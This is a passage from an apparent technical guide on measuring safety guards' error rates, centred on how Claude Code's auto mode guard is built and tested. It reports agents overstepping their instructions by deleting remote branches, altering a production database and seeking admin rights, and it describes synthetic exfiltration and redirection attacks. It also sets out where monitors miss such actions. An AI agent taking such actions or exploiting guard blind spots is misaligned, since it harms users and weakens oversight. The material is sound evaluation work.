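The FPR rose seven- or eightfold when the guard read the plan instead of the instruction. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that an instruction such as "slice the bread" makes its purpose clear, while the plan lists steps such as picking up a knife without saying what they are for. Adding the picture reduced false flags at both points, but the guard also caught fewer harmful instructions, so the picture seems to have made it more lenient without making it better at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones.

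The FPR overstates the work lost in this case. With the text-only guard applied to the plan, the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 64.8% to 53.0%. This drop of about 12 percentage points is smaller than the 22% FPR because the robot would have failed many of the blocked tasks anyway.

RoboSafe, a guard that checks every action just before the robot performs it, let through the least harm of any guard tested. But it also stopped 91% of the safe tasks, and the robot completed only 11%.

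### What realistic test material contains

A team that wants to know its own FPR should build the test from records of its own product. Several properties matter:

- **Output of the deployed model.** A guard's accuracy depends on which model wrote the text. Wu and colleagues found that WildGuard's F1 on reasoning was 56% when Qwen models had written it and 67% when Gemma models had. For the larger ShieldGemma, the order was reversed, at 63% and 53%.
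- **Full context.** The guard should see the same earlier turns, instructions and attached records that it will see in use. The shoe shop's guard can't judge a reply about a refund without the order record.
- **Tool calls and their results.** An agent's guard needs tests in the exact format the agent produces, which is why Anthropic measured the FPR of Claude Code's auto mode on logged actions.
- **Ordinary length and format.** PGuard can score an answer every ten tokens as the model writes it. If one high score is enough for a flag, an answer of 500 tokens has 50 chances to cross the threshold, and an answer of 50 tokens has five. A test made of short answers would understate the FPR.
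- **The real mix of subjects and languages.** Of the 18 guards that Wu and colleagues tested, 17 had a higher F1 on Chinese prompts than on English ones.
- **Hard harmless cases.** The team should keep these in a group of their own and report their error rate separately, because they are rarer in traffic.

### Setting the threshold on recent traffic

If the guard produces a score, the operator can choose the false-positive rate it is willing to tolerate, such as 0.5%, and then set the threshold that gives that rate.

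1. Draw 10,000 recent items at random, whether or not the guard flagged them at the time. Score them with the guard exactly as it will run.
2. Sort the items by score, read the few hundred with the highest scores, and remove any real violations.
3. Leave 0.5% of the items, which is 50, above the line. The threshold is the 51st-highest score, and the guard flags anything above it. If several items share that score, they all stay below the line.
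4. Score a separate set of labelled violations. The share above the threshold is the recall.
5. Check the flagging rate again on traffic from a later week.

Skipping the second step can set the threshold far too high. If 1% of the traffic consists of violations, the sample contains about 100 of them, and they could fill all 50 places above the threshold. The guard would then miss at least half of the violations in the sample while flagging almost no acceptable items. Only the top of the list needs to be read, because a violation with a low score barely changes the threshold.

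The violations for the fourth step shouldn't all come from the guard's own past flags. The guard has already caught those, so they would inflate its measured recall.

Fifty items above the threshold give a usable but imprecise estimate of the false-positive rate (FPR). If 50 of 10,000 items are above the threshold, the true FPR is probably between about 0.4% and 0.7%. If five of 1,000 are, it could be between 0.2% and 1.2%. An operator who needs 95% confidence that the FPR is no higher than 0.5% can leave at most 38 of the 10,000 items above the threshold.

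The next table uses invented scores to show what happens when a threshold is set on one kind of material and applied to another. The hard prompts resemble those in an over-refusal benchmark, and the easy ones resemble those in Alpaca.

| Threshold | Live items flagged (of 10,000 acceptable) | Hard prompts flagged (of 1,000 acceptable) | Easy prompts flagged (of 1,000 acceptable) | Recall on 300 violations |
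| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 210 | 260 | 5 | 93% |
| 0.82 | 50 | 110 | 1 | 81% |
| 0.97 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 52% |

A team that aims for a 0.5% FPR on the hard prompts will choose a threshold of 0.97. Its live FPR will be 0.04%, but it will miss 87 more of the 300 violations than it would at 0.82. A team that aims for a 0.5% FPR on the easy prompts will choose a threshold of 0.50, and its live FPR will be 2.1%, more than four times the target.

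PGuard's results show the second mistake with real data. At its published settings on Qwen3-8B, PGuard flags 0.24% of Alpaca prompts, which meets a target of 0.5%. The same settings flag 7.43% of WildChat prompts, although some of those flags may be correct.

Tests on Alpaca also understate the computation needed to use PGuard as a first filter. Lin and colleagues propose sending a slower second guard only the answers that PGuard flags. They calculate that this avoids 99.8% of the calls to the second guard, because PGuard flagged 0.215% of Alpaca answers. The versions of PGuard they tested on WildChat flagged 4.4% to 5.4% of answers. At those rates, the second guard would have to check more than 20 times as many answers.

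False flags add up across a guard's categories, just as they do across separate calls. PGuard has 29 categories, each with its own threshold, and flags an item if any category's score exceeds its threshold. The operator should also count the items flagged in at least one category, and raise the thresholds until that total falls to 50.

### What a score means

Thresholds don't transfer from one guard to another, even within one family. One PGuard design flags a prompt for drug crimes at a score of 25%, while another design on the same Qwen model requires 83%. Lin and colleagues calibrated each version on held-out data but don't state their target error rate.

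A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of violations, so that 80% of the items with a score of 0.8 are violations. Calibration depends on the base rate. Suppose a guard is calibrated on a test in which half the items are violations. A score of 0.8 is then four times as common among violations as among acceptable items. If only 1 live item in 1,000 is a violation, an item with that score has about a 0.4% chance of being one. The procedure above avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

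Some guards return a label and no score. Their operators have a few options:

- If the operator runs the model itself, it can often read the probability that the model gave to the "unsafe" label and use that as a score. This works less well for models that reason first, as Liu and colleagues found at Meta.
- The operator can run the guard ten times on each item, with some randomness in its output, and use the number of flags as a score from 0 to 10. This costs ten times as much and gives only a few possible thresholds. None of them may come close to 0.5%.
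- A guard with graded labels already offers a choice. With Qwen3Guard, the operator can flag only unsafe items or controversial ones too, and measure the FPR and recall of each setting.
- If none of these works, the operator has to edit the policy. The measurement stays the same: run the guard on the 10,000 items, count the false flags, and if there are more than 50, start with the rule that caused the most.

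### Guard blocks and model refusals

When a request fails, the guard may have blocked it or the protected model may have refused it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues separated the two by searching the saved responses for the guard's fixed block message. With one guard in front of two models, the guard's share of all refusals was 0%, between 41% and 45%, or 99%, depending on what text the guard was given. A combined refusal count would not show these differences.

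The same confusion can lead to a badly tuned threshold. Suppose users receive 80 refusals of acceptable requests in a week, and the guard's log contains only 30 of them. Raising the guard's threshold can't prevent the other 50, and it might not prevent all 30 either, because the model could refuse some of the requests the guard lets through. Running those 30 requests through the model with the guard switched off would show how many refusals the guard adds.

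## Claude Code auto mode: a guard tuned on recorded agent actions

Anthropic tested a guard for its coding agent, Claude Code, on records from that product and published the error rates. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and in manual mode it asks the developer to approve each edit or command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, developers accepted 93% of these requests, and people who approve requests all day stop reading them closely. Developers could avoid the requests by confining the agent to a sandbox, which takes effort to configure, or by turning off permission checks, which left them with no protection.

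In auto mode, introduced in March 2026, a guard instead approves or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode from the 14th. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), in an edition checked on 12 November, lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

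Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which the agent went further than the user intended. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote code repository. In another, it tried to alter a production database. Anthropic tuned the guard for such overeager actions and for honest mistakes because it had specific examples of both from its own testing.

### Which actions reach the guard

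Most actions never reach the guard. Claude Code automatically allows tools that only read or search, and commands that match a narrow rule in the developer's settings. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, since the developer can review those edits through version control. The guard checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations elsewhere on the computer.

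Auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule that permits every Python script. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules were that broad. If the broad rules stayed in force, the guard would never check the commands that can do the most damage, and no change to its policy could fix that.

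### The policy: a fixed template and editable slots

The guard's prompt has fixed parts, which are the same for everyone, and slots that hold the operator's policy. In the March version that Anthropic describes, the fixed parts contain three kinds of instruction:

- **Evaluation rules** tell the guard to judge what an action would really do, whatever the command looks like on the surface. Several commands joined together count as one action.
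- **Intent rules** define permission. The user's request is authorised, and anything the agent decides to do on its own is not. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question and not an instruction.
- **A classification procedure** sets the order of the checks. The guard first looks for a matching block rule, then for an exception, then for evidence that the user wanted the action, and only then decides.

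The three slots hold the trusted environment, the block rules and the exceptions. The environment slot lists the repositories, storage buckets, domains and services that count as inside the organisation. By default, the guard trusts only the repository the agent is working in. The more than 20 default block rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The exceptions cover harmless actions that technically match a block rule, such as installing packages the project already lists as requirements.

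By October 2026, Anthropic's documentation had split the block rules into two lists, `hard_deny` and `soft_deny`, and set out this order of precedence:

1. A `hard_deny` rule blocks the action whatever the user has said.
2. A `soft_deny` rule blocks it unless an exception or the user's explicit request applies.
3. An `allow` rule, which is an exception, overrides a matching `soft_deny` rule.
4. A user message that directly describes the exact action overrides any soft block that remains.

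Asking the agent to "force-push this branch" (overwrite the shared copy of a branch) therefore authorises that action, while asking it to clean up the repository does not. OpenAI and ROOST recommend this kind of explicit precedence for gpt-oss-safeguard. All the entries are ordinary prose, and Anthropic suggests writing them as if for a new engineer.

The default policy's rules have changed as well as its layout. In March, the guard blocked direct pushes to a repository's main branch. The October documentation lists pushes to any branch of the current repository as allowed, including main, although the guard evaluates pushes to deployment branches separately and still blocks force pushes. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Some recorded actions labelled as violations in March would be acceptable in October, so error rates from the two dates are comparable only if somebody relabels the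 actions.

### What the guard reads

The guard reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code withholds the agent's prose from the guard so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action by claiming, for example, that the user had already agreed. It also withholds tool output, which can contain hostile text from files and web pages. A separate detector screens that output before the agent reads it.

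Anthropic tried two other inputs. Giving the guard the agent's prose and the tool output as well made it do worse on recorded overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's account more influence. Given only the tool calls, the guard missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for either version. A team testing only on dangerous actions would have chosen the version with tool calls alone and learned about the false positives from its users.

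The guard doesn't receive tool output, so if the agent cancels a job using a number the user never mentioned, the guard can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. By August, Anthropic had started giving the guard selected facts about the environment. It receives the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and before a push it receives a check of whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

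### Two stages and three test sets

The guard judges each action in up to two stages. In the first, the model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version) answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to err towards blocking. Actions that pass this stage run. If the model flags an action, it reads the prompt again with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. The second stage takes more computation per action, but it runs on fewer than one in ten, and the model can reuse most of the work from its first reading of the prompt.

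Anthropic tested the stages on three sets. The first contains 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' use of Claude Code. The second contains 52 real overeager actions from sessions in which an employee denied the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The third contains 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside the organisation (exfiltration).

| | FPR on 10,000 real calls | FNR on 52 overeager actions | FNR on 1,000 exfiltration attempts |
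| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After stage one | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| After stage two | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

As with OpenAI's fast filter in front of Safety Reasoner, stage two receives only what stage one flags, so it can only lower the FPR and raise the FNR. Its value depends on how much more often it clears false flags than correct ones. On the 10,000 real calls, stage one raised about 850 flags and stage two cleared about 810 of them, or 95%. It cleared about 11% of the correct flags on overeager actions and 4% of those on exfiltration attempts.

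That is a good trade for most users. If 1 in 1,000 checked actions were dangerous and the guard caught them at the table's rates for overeager actions, stage one alone would block about 86 actions per 1,000, and about 1% of those blocks would be correct. With both stages, the guard would block about 5 per 1,000, and about 17% of those blocks would be correct.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard correctly classified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes awaiting review) as permission for a force push. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent to the new one. The template already contains the right rule, but the guard misapplies it. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt and found no version whose benefits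 outweighed its drawbacks. The `hard_deny` list avoids the problem for exfiltration, because the guard no longer has to decide whether the user consented.

### Nine misses in 52

A 17% miss rate on 52 overeager actions corresponds to nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The stage-one rate of 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses, since three would give 5.8% and four would give 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, which would be sensible because the guard's verdicts vary, but doesn't mention doing so.

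Anthropic also used these 52 actions to tune stage one for higher recall and to compare the alternative inputs. Because they are not a held-out set, the true FNR may be higher. It may also be higher because an overeager action could enter the set only if an employee denied it or somebody noticed it later, which leaves out dangerous actions that looked harmless to everyone. Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number" and plans to enlarge the set.

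Sampling error matters much less for the FPR. Forty flags in 10,000 calls give an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. The labels are a bigger concern, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it confirmed that the 10,000 calls were benign. An employee's approval would be weak evidence, since users approve almost everything. If some of the 40 blocked calls were in fact dangerous, those blocks were correct and the guard's real FPR is below 0.4%. Reading the 40 records would settle this, and it would take little work to do and publish.

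Two other uncertainties could instead mean that the false-positive rate is higher than 0.4%. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 10,000 calls include ones that Claude Code would have allowed without consulting the guard. If half were of that kind, the 40 blocks would be 0.8% of the actions the guard judged. The calls also come from Anthropic's own staff, whose repositories and services may have been in the trusted environment during the test. A company that installs Claude Code without configuring it will get blocks when the agent pushes to the company's other repositories or writes to its storage. Anthropic's documentation says that listing the company's source-control organisation and main internal services resolves the most common false positives.

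### False blocks over a long session

With an FPR of 0.4% and independent errors, the chance of at least one false block grows with the length of the session:

| Acceptable actions checked | Chance of at least one false block |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 8% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 500 | 87% |

With stage one alone, a session of 100 checked actions would almost certainly have a false block.

Real errors are not independent. If the guard doesn't recognise a company's package registry, it will block the agent every time the agent tries to use it, while sessions that never use the registry will have no such blocks. Errors therefore affect fewer sessions than the table suggests, but each affected session gets several blocks.

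Auto mode is designed to limit the disruption from a false block. Claude Code gives the agent the guard's reason for the block and tells it to look for a safer route, not to work around the block. The agent then tries something else, and the user may not need to do anything. Anthropic says a false positive usually leads to a single retry. If the guard blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands control back to the user. If no user is present, the program stops instead.

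If false blocks were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sequences of three actions. Three blocks in a row therefore probably mean that the agent keeps trying something the guard consistently blocks. The cause could be an agent that is out of control or a gap in the policy, and the count alone doesn't show which.

The same problem affects a customer figure that Anthropic publicises. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May included a block, and takes this as a sign that the guard is useful without holding up legitimate tasks. But an FPR of 0.4% would produce a block in 10% of sessions if each had 26 checked actions, none of them dangerous. Someone at Gusto would have to read a sample of the blocks to learn how many were justified.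 One of its engineers did say that when the guard stopped him, the reasons given for the block made sense.

### Repairing a false block that keeps coming back

Claude Code lists blocked actions under "Recently denied", and the notice for each block shows the rule that the guard matched. The list omits actions that Claude Code stopped because the guard returned no usable verdict, so anyone counting interruptions has to add those separately. Anthropic recommends three fixes. If the agent needs a destination throughout its work, the user should add it to the trusted environment. If a command should run without review from now on, the user should write an `allow` rule. For a single action, the user only needs to state the intention in the next message and let the agent retry.

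The right choice depends on which list the matched rule is in. Suppose a company's agent uploads test reports to a storage bucket, and the guard blocks each upload as data exfiltration. The exfiltration rule is in the `hard_deny` list, so neither an `allow` rule nor the user's request can override it. The rule is sound, but the guard has no information that the bucket belongs to the company. Adding this one bucket to the environment fixes the false positive. Adding "all our buckets" would also fix it, but might let the agent copy confidential files to a bucket that customers can read.

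Leaving the entry `"$defaults"` out of a new list can do more harm than a badly worded rule, because the list then replaces the built-in rules instead of adding to them. For example, a `soft_deny` list containing only one new rule removes all the default soft blocks, including those on force pushes and production deployments. The guard would then flag less, which could make the edit look successful. The command `claude auto-mode config` shows which rules are in force, and `claude auto-mode critique` has a model look for entries that are ambiguous, redundant or likely to cause false positives. Both commands check only the text of the rules, so they don't replace regression tests.

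### The guard and 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared the guard with the human approval it would replace. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew the study was evaluating them, but not what it measured. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

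The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The guard blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the guard alone blocked 800 and the tester alone blocked six, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Guard blocked it | Guard allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

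The testers would have added very little as a second check. They blocked six of the 116 commands that the guard allowed, so giving both the testers and the guard a veto would have stopped 943 commands and raised recall from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers blocked 5% of the commands that the guard missed, compared with 15% of those it caught, so the missed commands seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

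These figures measure recall but not false positives. A guard that blocked every action would have stopped all 1,053 commands. To compare the guard and the testers fairly, Anthropic would also have to report how often each blocked the harmless commands in the same sessions. It reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests overall, but some of those rejections are justified.

The testers also had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own code. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the guard's block rate stayed the same. The drop supports Anthropic's view that people stop reading the requests. The test didn't measure how many dangerous commands a developer could catch by carefully reading a handful of requests a day.

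The same announcement includes a comparison of real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged and a model regraded. This comparison raises questions about reading logs, not about recall.

### Retesting on a set the developers never saw

Anthropic also commissioned a two-week pilot from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Other teams could copy the pilot's design. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real records of coding sessions, then shared some of the attacks with Anthropic, along with recommendations, and withheld the rest. Anthropic improved the guard, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and Apollo tested the new version on both the shared and withheld attacks.

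The new version caught about half of the held-out attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Reporting gains and losses separately shows that some attacks were newly missed, which the overall miss rate does not show.

The design lacks a set of acceptable actions, so a guard that had only become stricter would show the same fall in misses. Anthropic doesn't report an FPR before and after the change. Anyone copying the design should have the outside team hold back ordinary actions as well. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses.

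Another outside test, by Trajectory Labs, is even less informative about the guard. None of its 720 attempts to redirect the agent succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. However, the success rate without auto mode averaged only 0.09%, and at that rate 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) responded to the result by asking for more independent confirmation.

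### Independent measurements

Three outside teams have measured how often auto mode blocks acceptable actions, each with different material.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for software operations work. Each request made the user's goal clear, but not exactly which things the agent should change, how many, or how risky the change was. The agent took 253 actions that altered something. The guard judged 160 of them, wrongly blocking 31.9% of the acceptable ones and missing 70.3% of the violations. The other 93 were file edits inside the project, which auto mode lets through unchecked. With those included, auto mode missed 81.0% of the violations.

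The published rates imply 22 false blocks among 69 acceptable actions, a false-positive rate with a 95% interval of about 22% to 44%. Even the lower end is 55 times Anthropic's figure. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference in miss rates to the workload and don't consider it a contradiction, which seems right. When requests are ambiguous, the guard has to decide what the user consented to, and mistakes in that judgment also explain most of the misses Anthropic examined. Since both error rates are high, making the guard stricter or more lenient would only exchange one kind of error for the other.

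*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. The guard judged possible tool calls, some of which the task needed or permitted and some of which it did not. In three runs with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions, auto mode refused between four and eight of the 316 calls that the agent was entitled to make, a false-positive rate of 1.3% to 2.5%. Four other permission systems refused between 5% and 40% of the same calls. The agent completed 89.0% of the tasks with auto mode and 92.4% without it.

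Auto mode also allowed about 54% of the calls that the tasks didn't need. When Sharma and colleagues gave more weight to the more harmful calls, it allowed 30% by weight, against 8% to 13% for the main versions of the other four systems. These rates aren't FNRs under Anthropic's policy, because the test counts any call the task doesn't need, such as checking an account balance, while auto mode is meant to block only actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the environment. Sharma and colleagues took 73% of the labels from their own construction rules, which the underlying benchmark didn't confirm.

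*Ajar* also reports that repeated runs on identical input gave the same verdict only about 95% of the time. When Sharma and colleagues put the instruction to propose each call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, which fits the rule that a user's explicit request counts as permission. They had to move the instruction to the system prompt to get a usable test. A test that writes its dangerous actions into the user's request therefore doesn't measure overeager behaviour.

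In the third test, run in October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the official Claude Code program with Anthropic's rules and two stages, but had an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, judge the actions. Of 682 coding tasks, 14.8% ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran with no approval. The agent without approval ran outside Claude Code, so some of that difference may come from the surrounding software.

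The team then built 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same request and command, but in one, the program that the command runs also damages a file. The guard wrongly blocked the command in four of the safe tasks (3.9%), and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Rewording the policy can do little here, because the guard can't distinguish the two commands without information about what the program does.

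*Shall We Approve?* proposes running each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then showing the guard a short report of what changed. When this check replaced auto mode's own guard, harm in the dangerous tasks fell to 6.9% and false blocks fell to 2.0%. In a related comparison outside Claude Code, the same model wrongly blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks when it saw the whole conversation without the report, and 1.0% when it saw both. The shoe shop's guard needed the order record for the same reason. Anthropic decided to show its guard the state of the repository, which is a more limited version of this approach.

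| Test | Acceptable items blocked | Items that should have been stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: employees' calls and recorded overeager actions | 0.4% of calls | 17% missed |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous operations work | 31.9% of actions | 70.3% missed |
| Sharma and colleagues: everyday office and banking tasks | 1.3–2.5% of calls | about 54% of unneeded calls allowed |
| *Shall We Approve?*: identical commands with different effects | 3.9% of tasks | 62.7% of tasks ended in harm |

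None of the outside tests used ordinary coding traffic, so they don't confirm or refute Anthropic's 0.4% false-positive rate. A company whose developers tend to give vague instructions will probably see a higher rate.

### High-stakes work

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". It considered auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but arguably a step back for people who carefully read every request. In August, after the tester study, Anthropic still recommended that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

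Some customers follow this advice. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when a session touches production systems and then checks every tool call by hand. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands in their settings. Claude Code applies these prohibitions before the guard evaluates a command, and Anthropic's documentation says they hold in every mode.

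A developer can also keep auto mode on and write an "ask" rule that requires their approval for a few kinds of action, such as pushing code. Claude Code applies this rule before it consults the guard. Because such requests are rare, the developer is more likely to read them than the testers were after 50 prompts.

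## Reading the log of flags: the review of Claude Code sessions

In its August announcement, Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, only from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

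One scale measured the severity of the harm. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which separates harm the user requested from harm the agent caused on its own initiative.

At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher for manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions, which may be right, but the comparison supports that conclusion less strongly than it appears to.

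Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't publish how many sessions each mode had or how many the pipeline flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious unintended harm, and the pipeline flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally dangerous. Auto mode sessions might be flagged more often because more happens in them. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default. But more activity also means more opportunities for real harm, so the comparison could be biased in either direction.

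Users also chose which mode to work in. The Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode for production work is following Anthropic's advice, and damage to production scores 7 or higher on this scale. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more severe harm even if manual approval prevents it at least as well as auto mode does. Comparing only sessions that touched production systems would remove part of this problem.

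### Why a denial rate is not an FPR

Gusto reports that about 10% of session transcripts contain a denial, but this figure doesn't separate justified blocks from mistaken ones. To calculate a false-positive rate, Gusto would need to know how many acceptable actions the guard judged and how many of those it blocked.

Some denials result from failed checks. Anthropic's monitoring documentation for Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, lists four possible results of a check: allow, block, no usable verdict, and unavailable. Cowork denies the call in the last three cases, so a network fault can raise the denial rate even if the guard classifies calls the same way as before. A check that fails partway can also appear in the log as a block.

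Reading the log also requires knowing what each total counts. According to Future AGI's guide *Review guardrail activity*, the "Blocked" total in its monitoring product counts checks rather than requests, so a request that two checks block counts twice. An agent that retries a blocked action several times can also inflate a count of denials.

A sudden rise in denials is still worth investigating. When measured violations rise unusually at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues relabel the same sampled items and send those with the most influence on the estimate to experts before accepting the rise as real. An operator can similarly run last month's actions through the current guard. If it denies more of them than it did last month, the guard has changed, whether or not the agents' behavior has too.

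### What a log entry needs

That rerun is possible only if the log preserved what the guard read. A useful entry contains:

| Field | What a reviewer uses it for |
| --- | --- |
| The item and its context, exactly as the guard saw them | Judging the verdict and running the case again |
| Versions of the policy, the guard model and the settings | Separating errors that an edit has already fixed from current ones |
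| Verdict, rule cited and score, if there is one | Grouping errors and finding items near the threshold |
| Action taken, including failed checks | Separating blocks from warnings and technical faults |
| What the user or agent did next | Finding likely mistakes and measuring the disruption |
| Session and request identifiers | Connecting retries that have one cause |

In one block that Anthropic describes from its own staff's sessions, a user asked for read-only billing access and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. A log with only the command would show a role assignment, which might be legitimate, so the reviewer has to read the request to see that the block was right.

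A reviewer sometimes also needs information the guard didn't have, such as the tool output that auto mode withholds from it. This information belongs in a separate field, so that the reviewer can tell whether the guard misread a rule or lacked the information.

Products differ in what they log. According to UiPath's *Monitoring guardrails*, traces of the company's agents show the type of detection, its severity, the action taken, and whether the guardrail applied to the agent, the model or a tool. In Cowork, the log of a permission decision can include the permission mode, the guard's verdict and the rule's name, and an identifier links it to everything else that followed from the same prompt. Anthropic's traces for Claude Code record the wait for a permission decision separately from the tool's execution. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues record more about versions, storing those of the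 prompt, policy and model with each output.

What the user does after a block can help a reviewer judge the block, but it is easy to overinterpret. If a user runs the blocked command by hand a minute later, the block may well have been a false positive. But users approve almost everything, so a user's decision to run the command is only weak evidence that it was safe.

### Finding the rule that causes most errors

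Suppose a guard judged 100,000 agent actions last month and flagged 500. Reviewers read 200 of the flags, chosen at random, and decide that 60 were real violations and 140 were false positives. Grouped by rule, this invented log looks like this:

| Rule cited | Flags in the log | Flags reviewed | False positives found | Estimated false positives in the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending data outside the organisation | 240 | 96 | 88 | 220 |
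| Deleting files the agent did not create | 130 | 52 | 30 | 75 |
| Weakening security settings | 80 | 32 | 12 | 30 |
| Changing production systems | 50 | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 500 | 200 | 140 | 350 |

The first rule causes 63% of the false positives, so the reviewers should start with it and sort its 88 errors by destination. If 70 of them involve the company's own storage, the guard probably needs a list of trusted destinations, and the rule itself can stay.

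The number of false positives is a better guide than precision to which rule to fix first. A rule that fired twice and was wrong both times has a precision of 0%, but fixing it would remove only two false positives. Estimates from small groups are also unreliable. Half of the 20 reviewed flags on production systems were false, and the 95% interval for that share runs from 27% to 73%. Before ranking the rules, the team should check how many sessions the flags came from, because one agent retrying the same upload 60 times could account for a quarter of the flags under the first rule.

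Rule names can be too broad to reveal a pattern. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe an Anthropic system that groups conversations by subject. A model summarises each conversation, the system clusters similar summaries, and a model gives each cluster a title. The team ran it on a random sample of Claude.ai conversations and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. They compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged.

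In clusters with many flags and low scores, the flags were probably false positives. These clusters included requests for help with résumés, programming questions related to security or networking, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the classifiers confused the personal details in résumés with attempts to target or track someone. Because the sample was random, the comparison also revealed content the classifiers had missed. For example, they often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

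Flag rates and concern scores had a correlation of 0.71 across clusters, so clusters with higher concern scores tended to have higher flag rates. The correlation isn't an error rate, because it would have been the same if the classifiers had flagged twice as many conversations in every cluster. The team treated the model's scores as the truth for this comparison and did not publish an overall FPR. Clio is still a cheap way to decide what to read first, since analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, according to the paper.

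### Estimating recall from unflagged actions

The 200 reviewed flags give a precision of 30%, so about 150 of the 500 flags are real. Recall can't be estimated from these flags, because a guard could produce the same 500 whether it missed five violations or 5,000. Review tools can make this limitation easy to overlook. In Future AGI's product, reviewers can mark a verdict as a false negative, but only for checks that fired.

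The remedy is to read some unflagged actions too. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 of the 99,500, chosen at random, and find two violations. Then:

- Missed violations ≈ 2 / 2,000 × 99,500 ≈ 100
- Recall ≈ 150 / (150 + 100) = 60%
- FPR ≈ 350 / (350 + 99,400) ≈ 0.35%

The FPR estimate is fairly reliable. Its denominator is the number of acceptable actions, which is nearly all of them however many violations the guard missed. Allowing for sampling error in the 200 flags the reviewers read, the FPR is between about 0.32% and 0.38%.

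The recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two violations found in 2,000 unflagged actions. The 95% interval for that rate is about 0.012% to 0.36%, or between 12 and 359 missed violations among all the unflagged actions. Recall could therefore be anywhere from roughly 29% to 93%. Even if the review had found no violations in the 2,000, recall could still have been as low as 45%.

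### Sampling near the threshold

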